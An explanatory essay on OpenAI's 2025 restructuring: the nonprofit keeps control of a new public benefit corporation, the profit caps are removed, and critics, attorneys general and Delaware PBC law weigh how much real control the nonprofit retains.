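# OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control through a public benefit corporation

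## The decision of May 2025 and the plan it replaced

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. This reversed a plan, public since December 2024, to give that control to a for-profit company. OpenAI kept most other parts of the plan. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests, and OpenAI would still remove the limits on investors' profits.

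Much of the argument since has been about the word "control". The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business before the announcement and would still control it afterwards, but the business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors would have a different duty. How much that matters depends on how much control the nonprofit had before.

### The structure of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research lab with no products. It was legally a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), whose mission, as currently worded, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Donations could not cover the cost of building such systems. OpenAI (2024) reports that it raised $137 million in cash as a charity and estimated in 2019 that it would need around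 $10 billion to build AGI.

In 2019 the nonprofit's board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. It began as a partnership called OpenAI LP and later became a limited liability company (the LLC). Investors could put money into it and employees could hold a share of its profits, but neither group ran it. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit. Through this company, the nonprofit managed the LLC itself, whereas a majority shareholder in an ordinary corporation elects the directors and mostly leaves the business to them.

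The LLC's operating agreement, a contract that bound every investor and employee, put the mission ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI staff, lawyers and nonprofit groups, quoted the clause in a May 2025 letter. It says the company's duties to the mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". (The Charter, OpenAI's public statement of how it means to pursue the mission, includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.) The same notice appears on the front page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract of an affiliated company, next to a warning that the company may never make a profit. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, investor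 agreements advised people to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI (2019) also announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

OpenAI also capped investors' profits. It negotiated a limit with each investor, and everything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times the money they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds, but Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would not disclose the multiple it had agreed with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year. A cap as high as 100 times only limits returns if the company becomes enormously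 valuable, and OpenAI reasoned that AGI would make it so.

The nonprofit therefore had two financial claims on the LLC. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, describes them as a capped stake, which the nonprofit received for assets it moved into the for-profit in 2019, and a residual stake in whatever remained once everyone else had reached their caps. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), to which OpenAI was replying, argues that the nonprofit would get no profits for years, and after that no more than 2 percent for the foreseeable future.

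### Why two attorneys general had a say

A company's shareholders can sue directors who neglect their interests. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, may be too numerous and scattered to sue. Responsibility for protecting their interests therefore lies with the attorney general, a state's chief law officer. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, as the Delaware Department of Justice explained in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

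The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) relied heavily on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those in control of a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

California was also involved because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners argued from case law that California's attorney general can protect an out-of-state charity's assets if the charity built them up in California and does its main work there. OpenAI declined to argue the scope of the office's authority in its reply. Public Citizen, a consumer group, pointed out in a letter to the California office that the attorney general can sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes.

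Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could oversee OpenAI's commercial decisions because the charity's board managed the LLC. Their authority over those decisions would shrink if the charity managed less. An attorney general has no such power over an ordinary company's choice between profit and purpose.

### What the directors of a PBC must balance

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. This rule is looser than the one for conventional Delaware corporations, whose directors may consider other groups' interests only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' interests, according to the law firm Cooley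 (2026).

The statute does not rank the three interests, so directors have considerable freedom. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed this in July 2026, ruling that PBC directors who approve a change of control do not have to maximize stockholder value. Directors may give up some money to serve the company's public purpose, but the balancing duty does not require them to put that purpose first.

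Members of the public cannot enforce the public benefit requirement either, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only significant shareholders can enforce the requirement. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case of their doing so as of May 2025.

### The December 2024 plan

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI would move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a PBC (The Markup, 2025). OpenAI gave its own version of the plan on 27 December, in which the LLC would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would exchange its claims on the LLC for shares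 in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers considered fair. ProMarket (2025) described this as a minority stake. OpenAI said it needed capital from investors who, at this scale, wanted conventional equity.

OpenAI did not explicitly say that it would remove the profit caps, though its plan to issue ordinary shares suggested this and the press reported it. It also did not explicitly say that the nonprofit would lose control, an omission The Markup noticed. But the PBC was to run and control the business, which seems to leave the nonprofit with nothing to control. The Delaware Department of Justice later said the proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit side.

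### Opposition to the plan

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to the early news. Her office hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder whose company xAI competed with OpenAI, had sued in federal court that August, accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding principles. At the end of December, Jennings told the court in a brief that she was reviewing the plan, Business Standard reported. Bonta declined to join the case in April 2025, saying that Musk had not shown how his joining would benefit the public, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

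On 9 April a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders, including the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned Bonta to halt OpenAI's restructuring, determine the value of its charitable assets and move them to a separate nonprofit with a genuinely independent board. The petition followed a precedent from the 1990s, when California regulators demanded that nonprofit health providers turning into for-profit companies give the full value of their charitable assets to new, independent foundations.

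Leaving the existing nonprofit in charge would not have met those demands. The petitioners thought that the 2019 structure had been lawful only because the nonprofit's board had clear control, and that the events of November 2023 had shown that the board lacked it. By their account, after the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, people with a financial interest in OpenAI got the decision overturned and several directors replaced. OpenAI rejected that account and attributed Altman's return to support from virtually all its employees.

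The open letter of 17 April, Not For Private Gain, urged both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and a number of law professors. Not For Private Gain argued that no payment could make up for the loss of control, because no sum would buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had. It compared the plan to a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

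They also noted that although investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found the profit caps unfamiliar, OpenAI had not explained why simplifying the structure required removing nonprofit control. Eighteen days later, OpenAI dropped the caps and kept nonprofit control.

### The announcement of 5 May

OpenAI (2025) published a short statement from Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, above a letter from Altman to employees. Taylor also spoke to reporters on a call.

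The LLC would become a PBC, which Taylor described as a structure that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". Altman noted that two competitors, Anthropic and xAI, already used this form. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) pointed out in their Associated Press report, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, that OpenAI's version would be unusual among AI companies because a nonprofit's board would control it. The PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

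Altman now said explicitly in the letter that OpenAI would replace its capped-profit arrangement with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world with many. He called the move a change of structure and "not a sale".

Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would likely be the nonprofit's existing board members. The nonprofit would also become a "large shareholder", with a holding that independent financial advisers would support, but Taylor declined to say how large. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* that the nonprofit would become the largest shareholder, which was not in OpenAI's announcement.

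Taylor described the new plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure, PYMNTS reported. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI abandons plan to spin off for-profit arm* (2025) compared it with the December plan and found one key difference, the nonprofit's control. Taylor's description is accurate about who would be in charge, but the new plan was much closer to December's in its legal form and investors' returns.

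OpenAI attributed the reversal to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice later cited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI did not list the nonprofit's powers on 5 May. A large shareholder does not necessarily hold most of the votes, so control would presumably require some special right. Not For Private Gain cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. OpenAI gave some of these details in its letter of 15 May to Bonta, which promised the nonprofit the sole power to appoint PBC directors, the power to remove them at any time and for any reason, and a right of consent over significant decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

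The phrase "the same mission" did not settle whether the mission would still come first. The LLC's contract had put the mission above profit. In a PBC, the mission would be one of three interests that directors would have to balance, unless OpenAI wrote a stronger duty into the certificate of incorporation, which it did not promise to do on 5 May. The letter of 15 May described the directors' duty as the ordinary statutory balance.

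Not For Private Gain also said it was unclear whether a majority of the PBC's directors would be independent and whether the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it would carry over. By default, the PBC would own AGI, which the old structure reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

It was also unclear whether the new plan would satisfy the investors. SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, noted that the Japanese group SoftBank could cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as an independent for-profit company by the end of the year. Altman still expected a large investment from SoftBank.

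Neither attorney general endorsed the plan that week. O'Brien and Beaty reported that Bonta's office said it was reviewing the plan and called it "an ongoing matter", while Jennings's office did not immediately respond to them. The Delaware Department of Justice later said it spent the following months reviewing the new plan. It did not issue its statement of no objection until October, after OpenAI had agreed to conditions.

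As of 5 May 2025, the old structure and the two plans compared as follows.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Nonprofit manages the LLC through a company it wholly owns | PBC runs and controls the business; nonprofit does philanthropy | Nonprofit controls the PBC and chooses its directors; other powers not stated |
| **Directors' duty** | Mission takes precedence over profit | Balance shareholders' money, affected people's interests and the mission | Same balance by default; no stated priority for the mission |
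| **Profit caps** | 100 times the investment for first investors, negotiated for others; excess to the nonprofit | Ordinary shares; press reports that the caps would go | No caps |
| **Nonprofit's stake** | A capped stake plus everything above the caps | Shares at a "fair valuation"; a minority stake, according to ProMarket | A "large" shareholding of undisclosed size |

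## OpenAI's case that the nonprofit keeps control

OpenAI made its fullest argument for the new plan in a 13-page letter that its outside lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May 2025 in response to the 9 April petition. The letter became public when Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, obtained a copy.

### The need for capital

OpenAI's argument begins with its Charter, which commits it to staying at the cutting edge of AI because a lab that falls behind would have little influence over AGI's effects on society. Staying there is expensive. OpenAI told Bonta that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Google had committed to spending $75 billion on AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. Altman wrote in his letter to employees that making OpenAI's services broadly available required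 hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

OpenAI warned that if it could not keep up, a few companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI. By this reasoning, a change that brings in money serves OpenAI's mission even if it also makes investors richer.

As evidence that the old structure hindered fundraising, OpenAI said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the LLC did not offer conventional shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change in structure. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported a deadline of the end of 2025 for the round led by SoftBank and two years for an earlier round in fall 2024.

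The claim about reluctant investors is hard to check. Obsolete pointed out that Bloomberg had described the fall 2024 round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than OpenAI sought. Both accounts may be true, since some investors can turn down a round that others overfill, but a company with an oversubscribed round does not look short of capital. According to O'Brien and Beaty, Altman told reporters on 5 May that plenty of investors did not appreciate the mission and that he was "happy not to have their money".

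The investment conditions are better evidence. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out a $10 billion payment in April and a second payment of up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would be only $10 billion if OpenAI had not by then completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" (the order in which a company pays out money to its investors). SoftBank planned to pass up to $10 billion of the total to other investors, which is why reports usually put its own commitment at $30 billion. OpenAI signed these terms on 31 March 2025, three months after announcing that it would restructure, so it had helped create the deadline it was now citing.

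This evidence supports a move to ordinary shares, but does not show that investors needed the nonprofit to give up control. Altman conceded that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company", but he thought the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. He seems to have been right, since SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that SoftBank had made its final payment of $22.5 billion, which had depended on the restructuring.

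The funding argument also partly persuaded the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had called the December plan one of the biggest thefts in human history. In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, he accepted ordinary shares as a potentially fair compromise, provided that OpenAI carried it out fairly. He reasoned that a company whose structure puts off investors has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

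### The end of the profit caps

Altman did not explain why the caps would suit a world with one dominant AGI project but not a world with many. The reason is presumably competition. If only one company had AGI, it could earn so much that investors would reach their caps and most of the money would go to the nonprofit. If several companies sold similar systems, competition would hold profits down, no investor would reach a cap, and the caps would only make the investment harder to understand.

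Mowshowitz replied that caps matter even without a single winner if a handful of large companies each earn very high profits. If competition did keep profits low, the caps would do no real harm. Investors apparently expected the caps to cost them money. Muppidi wrote in *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* that without a restructuring, newer investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital could not have made major gains.

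Mowshowitz's later *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cited the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps went up to only about $272 billion, while OpenAI was reportedly looking to go public at a value of $1 trillion. If both figures are roughly right, much of the company's value would have been above the caps and therefore belonged to the nonprofit, even if OpenAI did not dominate AGI.

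OpenAI's argument about timing was better. The petitioners themselves had complained that the nonprofit would have to wait a long time for profits under the 2019 structure. Ordinary shares have value immediately, and OpenAI told Bonta that the exchange would give the nonprofit "more immediate access to capital" for charitable work. Taylor's September 2025 *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* put the planned stake at more than $100 billion.

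The nonprofit would therefore trade most of an enormous but uncertain payoff for wealth it could use soon. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the payoff is, and OpenAI designed the profit caps in 2019 because it took that possibility seriously.

### The three powers

The letter promised the nonprofit the power to choose directors, the power to remove them at will, and a right of consent over significant decisions. OpenAI's post of 5 May had mentioned none of these, and Taylor's reported remarks that day covered only the choice of directors, so the other two powers were new.

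Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring may replace one problem*, asked whether new investors could shrink the nonprofit's stake and, with it, the nonprofit's control. If the nonprofit alone could appoint directors, it would keep control however few shares it held. OpenAI later attached this right to a separate class of stock, and Fortune (2026) noted that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board.

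The nonprofit could remove the PBC's directors before their terms ended. If they stood by a chief executive whom the nonprofit no longer trusted, it could replace them with directors willing to dismiss that person. Axios concluded from the 5 May announcement that the board could in theory fire OpenAI's leadership again, as it had in November 2023, but considered this extremely unlikely because Altman now had much tighter control of the board. The nonprofit's consent rights would let it block a sale or a new mission without replacing anyone.

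The nonprofit would have powers broadly similar to those of a majority shareholder in an ordinary corporation, without needing a majority of the shares. But it would have less power than it did as the LLC's manager, when it could decide any question itself. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that the new powers were "a far cry" from the old ones.

The letter is weakest on the directors' duty. OpenAI described the existing structure as one "with profit always subordinated to the social mission". Two pages later, it accepted that PBC directors must balance the mission against other interests. It presented the PBC as under the nonprofit's control, just as the LLC was, but did not explain how a duty to balance profit and mission could have the same effect as a rule that put the mission first.

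OpenAI could have replied that Delaware law does not rank those interests, so the nonprofit could appoint directors inclined to give the mission a lot of weight, and remove any who did not. That would work only if the nonprofit's board were willing to use its powers. As evidence of the board's strength, OpenAI pointed to five independent directors added in the months after November 2023, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a new Mission & Strategy Committee. Yet five months before the letter, OpenAI's board had been planning to hand the business over to the PBC.

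### The legal defense

The petitioners had accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets pass into private hands and of violating its tax-exempt status. OpenAI first answered that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion", because the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit and the company becoming a PBC was already a for-profit. It argued that the health providers of the 1990s were therefore a poor precedent, and that regulators had in any case acted under a statute specific to health facilities. OpenAI also saw no reason to value the nonprofit's assets as if someone were buying control, so it considered irrelevant Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit, which the petitioners had cited.

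The nonprofit would have remained a nonprofit under the December plan as well. OpenAI had given the petitioners a similar answer before it changed course. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes a spokesman as saying, "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work." OpenAI also told Bonta it was "just not true" that it proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work, but Obsolete noted that ending that control had been the publicly understood plan when the petitioners wrote.

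This defense depends on how much control the nonprofit keeps. If the nonprofit keeps all of it, investors owe it only a fair price for its financial claims, but no one has offered to pay for any control it gives up.

Second, OpenAI argued that the nonprofit had not lost its assets. A California deputy attorney general had written to the company in December 2024 that its articles of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to its charitable purpose, KQED reported. OpenAI said that even if all its assets were held in a charitable trust, as the petitioners maintained, those assets were now principally the nonprofit's capped and residual stakes in the LLC. The nonprofit still held both stakes, and an independent valuation had found the capped stake equal in value to the assets the nonprofit gave up for it. OpenAI also argued that giving employees a financial interest had not diverted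 charitable assets, because it could not recruit the people it needed otherwise.

This answer is fairly persuasive about the money, but it counts only the nonprofit's financial stakes and leaves out the board's control. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners called the 2019 structure "technically acceptable" only because the board had that control. OpenAI also did not respond to the petitioners' complaint that it had dropped a commitment to open-source research from its founding purpose and then put earlier donations toward the new purpose.

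### The Mozilla comparison

On tax status, OpenAI replied that it was not unusual for a charity to work through a business, even one that also benefited employees and investors. It cited Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser. The charitable Mozilla Foundation controls a for-profit subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, which has made deals with companies such as Google and Yahoo.

The comparison with Mozilla is good in some ways, because OpenAI was proposing much the same chain of command. When the Mozilla Foundation set up the Mozilla Corporation in 2005, it moved most of its staff and its main products there and kept only three employees, according to Mozilla's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The Foundation's board appointed the members of the Corporation's separate board.

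Mozilla's ownership, however, was very different from what OpenAI plans. The Mozilla Foundation owned the whole Corporation, and all of the Corporation's income was to further the Foundation's goals. Baker, the Corporation's president, wrote in *Organizing the Mozilla Project* (2005) that it was "not an investment vehicle or an IPO candidate". Hecker added in *The Mozilla Foundation reorganization* (2005) that it had no outside investors and gave employees no stock. Its directors therefore had no outside shareholders to satisfy. Google and Yahoo were Mozilla's business partners, whereas Microsoft and SoftBank would own part of OpenAI's PBC, and the PBC's directors would have to weigh those investors' returns against the mission. Mozilla shows that a charity can control a business by appointing its board, but not that this works once outside investors own much of the business.

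### How investors reacted

Key investors found the new structure acceptable, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). The article added that, according to Altman, SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. The week after the decision, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that "nothing has really changed", NBC DFW reported. Altman described the plan as a compromise that left investors happy to keep funding OpenAI, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control*.

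Microsoft, which had invested or committed at least $13 billion, took longer to agree. It was still negotiating in May, and by September it had signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI.

Critics were suspicious of the investors' calm. Obsolete noted that investors had reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control after the board fired Altman in November 2023, and had then secured the right to take back money if OpenAI did not restructure. If they were now comfortable with a plan that kept the nonprofit in control, that control had probably weakened. Lovely thought the change in directors' duties was likely one reason they were comfortable.

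That may be so, but investors were also content because the caps on their profits were being removed. SoftBank's published terms required a change to the waterfall and did not mention ending the nonprofit's control, so Goto could say that nothing had changed without having a view on how strong that control would be. The published terms are only a summary, however, and Reuters described the funding as contingent on a transition to for-profit status. The investors' reaction is good evidence that they got the financial terms they wanted, but it tells us little about how much control the nonprofit would have.

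OpenAI responded to the suspicion through Taylor, who said the new arrangement would be "extremely close" to the existing one. Outsiders could not fully check this because OpenAI had described the LLC's operating agreement on its website but not published it, as Whitmer pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*. Jennings, whose office could investigate, said she would review whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity".

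## The critics' case that the plan was not enough

The critics of the May plan wanted different things. Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep more of its control. Public Citizen and a coalition of California charities thought the nonprofit had never used the control it had, and wanted others to hold its assets. Musk wanted a court to undo the for-profit company.

### The letter of 12 May

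A week after the announcement, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote again to Bonta and Jennings. The five signatories included Whitmer; Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book about PBCs. They thought the new plan "might be a step in the right direction". OpenAI had published few details, so they assessed how the plan would work under Delaware law if OpenAI made no extra commitments.

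The signatories wanted to know whether anyone could still make OpenAI put the mission first. The old structure had provided ways to do so through the LLC's contract, the nonprofit's management of the LLC and the attorneys general's authority over the nonprofit's board. The signatories argued that the new plan would weaken all three by default.

The critics first argued that a PBC's directors would only have to balance the mission against other interests, no matter who elected them. Even if it held every vote, the nonprofit could not impose its own duties on those directors.

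They then turned to control. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few fundamental transactions, but they do not run the company. The letter quotes *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), in which the Delaware Supreme Court said, "Shareholders' control is often latent and indirect in form." Tong noted in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* that the nonprofit, as the LLC's manager, had day-to-day power, including the power to fire executives. As a controlling shareholder, it could perhaps fire the PBC's directors if they grossly undermined the mission, but on 12 May it was unclear whether OpenAI would give it even that power.

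The last step followed from this. If the nonprofit's board had less power over the business, Bonta and Jennings would have less to enforce.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, "full stop", according to Semafor's *OpenAI's for-profit plan switch isn't enough, opponents say* (2025). This did not address the signatories' objection. They had assumed that the nonprofit would have voting control and were questioning how much that control was worth.

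OpenAI's letter to Bonta three days later answered one of their questions by promising the nonprofit the power to remove directors at any time. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) replied in June, in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, that the promised powers were necessary but "far from sufficient". A right to block a sale or a new mission gives the nonprofit no say over how the PBC develops and releases its technology. They warned that the attorneys general might find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment".

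### Whether new directors would choose differently

The nonprofit could replace a PBC board that put profit first, which seems to answer much of this. Not For Private Gain had already argued in a footnote that replacing the directors might not change the outcome. Suppose the directors decided that their duty required them to release a profitable product, and the nonprofit dismissed them because it thought the product unsafe. The new directors would face the same circumstances and owe the same duty, so they might have to make the same choice, even if they expected the nonprofit to fire them too.

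Directors' duty to balance competing interests rarely leads to one answer. Under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they satisfy that duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Two boards could make opposite decisions about releasing the same product, and both would probably be within the law.

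In May 2025 courts had hardly tested this rule, and the law firm Weil still described the case law as scarce in 2026. The Chancery ruling of July 2026 is the best guide so far. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and urgently needed cash. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue by two lenders that would raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Holders of more than half the stock had objected to the board in writing. A group with nearly 30 percent then sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

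In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed the case under section 365(b). The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had complained only about stockholders' money, one of the three interests that directors must balance. Greco and Guarnera (2026) concluded in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that section 365(b) works like the business judgment rule, under which courts mostly defer to informed and disinterested directors.

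This is one trial court's decision about a rescue loan, and Cook left open whether courts should examine more closely whether a PBC board acted reasonably when control of the company changes hands. Still, if stockholders could not win that case, OpenAI's investors would probably struggle to win one against directors who gave up some revenue for safety. The replacement-director argument is therefore too strong as stated in the May letter, because the nonprofit could choose directors who favored the mission and the law would very likely let them act on it.

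Dorff and Whitmer made a more careful version of the argument in June. They wrote that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose, and that even directors chosen by a nonprofit may do so. I think this version holds up, because the same discretion protects directors whether they favor the mission or profit.

 The nonprofit could not show that such a director had broken the law. It could only dismiss the director.

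In its November 2025 *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, Not For Private Gain accepted that the power to hire and fire would be strong if held by people loyal only to the mission. But Taylor had said in May that the PBC's first directors would likely be the nonprofit's own board members, who would then have to dismiss themselves to use that power.

### Who can sue over a PBC's purpose

If the nonprofit did not enforce the balancing duty, few others could. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce it. In a publicly listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent.

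At OpenAI's estimated value in September 2025, roughly $500 billion, 2 percent would be $10 billion of stock. A stock market listing would cut the threshold to $2 million. That would let far more people sue, but they would still have to overcome section 365(b), and most people who buy shares want a return on them. The nonprofit would own enough stock to sue, but it would have little reason to if it could remove the directors instead.

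Outsiders might not know if something was wrong. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it does not have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

### What the letter asked for

Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write into the PBC's certificate of incorporation that officers and directors owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of shareholders' interests. It also asked them to require that this clause be at least as detailed and as favorable to the mission as the LLC's contract.

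OpenAI should also make that duty enforceable. It could give the nonprofit, by contract, at least the powers it had over the LLC, including the power to fire the PBC's executives and directors, and protect those powers from later amendment or dilution. Or it could write a separate enforcement system into the certificate, at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general's existing oversight. Dorff and Whitmer later suggested that a commission of AI experts could handle this enforcement.

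The letter's legal basis is a Delaware provision that lets a certificate regulate directors' powers in any way not contrary to state law. One could object that a clause putting the mission first would conflict with the statutory duty to balance three interests. The attorneys general evidently did not think that duty ruled out every such clause, since they later required one for safety and security decisions.

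### Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI

Public Citizen rejected the plan on 5 May for nearly the opposite reason. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, thought the plan kept a status quo that had already failed. He saw "nothing discernible" that the nonprofit had done to restrain the business, so he thought preserving its formal control would achieve little. Public Citizen wanted the business to pay its fair value, probably close to $100 billion, to new charities and then become independent. The existing nonprofit would be dissolved.

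Weissman set out evidence in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that September. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulating AI was essential, but by early 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI rules. When the BlackRock executive Adebayo Ogunlesi joined the nonprofit's board, Taylor had welcomed him by praising his commercial record. OpenAI also reportedly planned to invest in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman was helping to found.

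These examples fit a board that does whatever the business wants, but also one that believes OpenAI must succeed commercially to have any influence over AGI. Directors can also restrain managers in private, where outsiders might not see it. But the new directors and stricter conflict policy that OpenAI cited to Bonta are not examples of the board overruling the business either. The clearest known example is the board's firing of Altman in November 2023, which was soon reversed.

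Weissman argued that the new plan might even make matters worse. The nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors and probably be its largest shareholder, so other shareholders could not discipline the managers. Judging by its record, the nonprofit would not discipline them either. However, a board that put the mission first would also need this protection from other shareholders.

EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the April petition, also wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* valued those assets at up to $300 billion. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in early 2025 at a valuation of $340 billion, so the coalition was treating most of the company's value as charitable. OpenAI counted only the nonprofit's financial stakes in the LLC as charitable assets.

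The coalition met Bonta in May and sent another letter in June, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. It wanted a new nonprofit, with a board chosen through a transparent process, to hold the assets and monitor OpenAI's commercial operations. Its model was Blue Cross of California, according to KPBS (2025). KPBS also quoted Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who said of the October deal, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here."

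Oversight matters because a payout alone would leave nobody with a duty to steer the business toward the mission. Public Citizen's May proposal had this problem, but by September the group wanted new charities to receive the nonprofit's controlling interest as well as its money.

EyesOnOpenAI (2026) wrote to Bonta again in May 2026, citing evidence from Musk's trial. It argued that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. The coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public and to review whether the nonprofit's governance was independent enough.

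### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed the May announcement within hours as "a transparent dodge", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal 'Changes Nothing'* (2025). He said charitable assets would still benefit private people, including Altman and the investors. Hu and Tong (2025), in *Elon Musk to go ahead with lawsuit against OpenAI*, also reported complaints that OpenAI's AI would remain closed-source and that the nonprofit's ownership stake would shrink sharply. An OpenAI spokesperson called the lawsuit "a bad-faith attempt to slow us down".

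The complaint about the nonprofit's stake is only partly right. The nonprofit would lose its claim to profits above the caps, but it would get more ordinary equity than the roughly 2 percent that Not For Private Gain estimated it had before.

Musk's motives for defending the charity were also in question. When Bonta declined to join Musk's suit, he wrote that Musk seemed to want the charitable assets for his own purposes, Fidelity reported. Musk's lawyer replied that Bonta had misunderstood Musk's bid for OpenAI.

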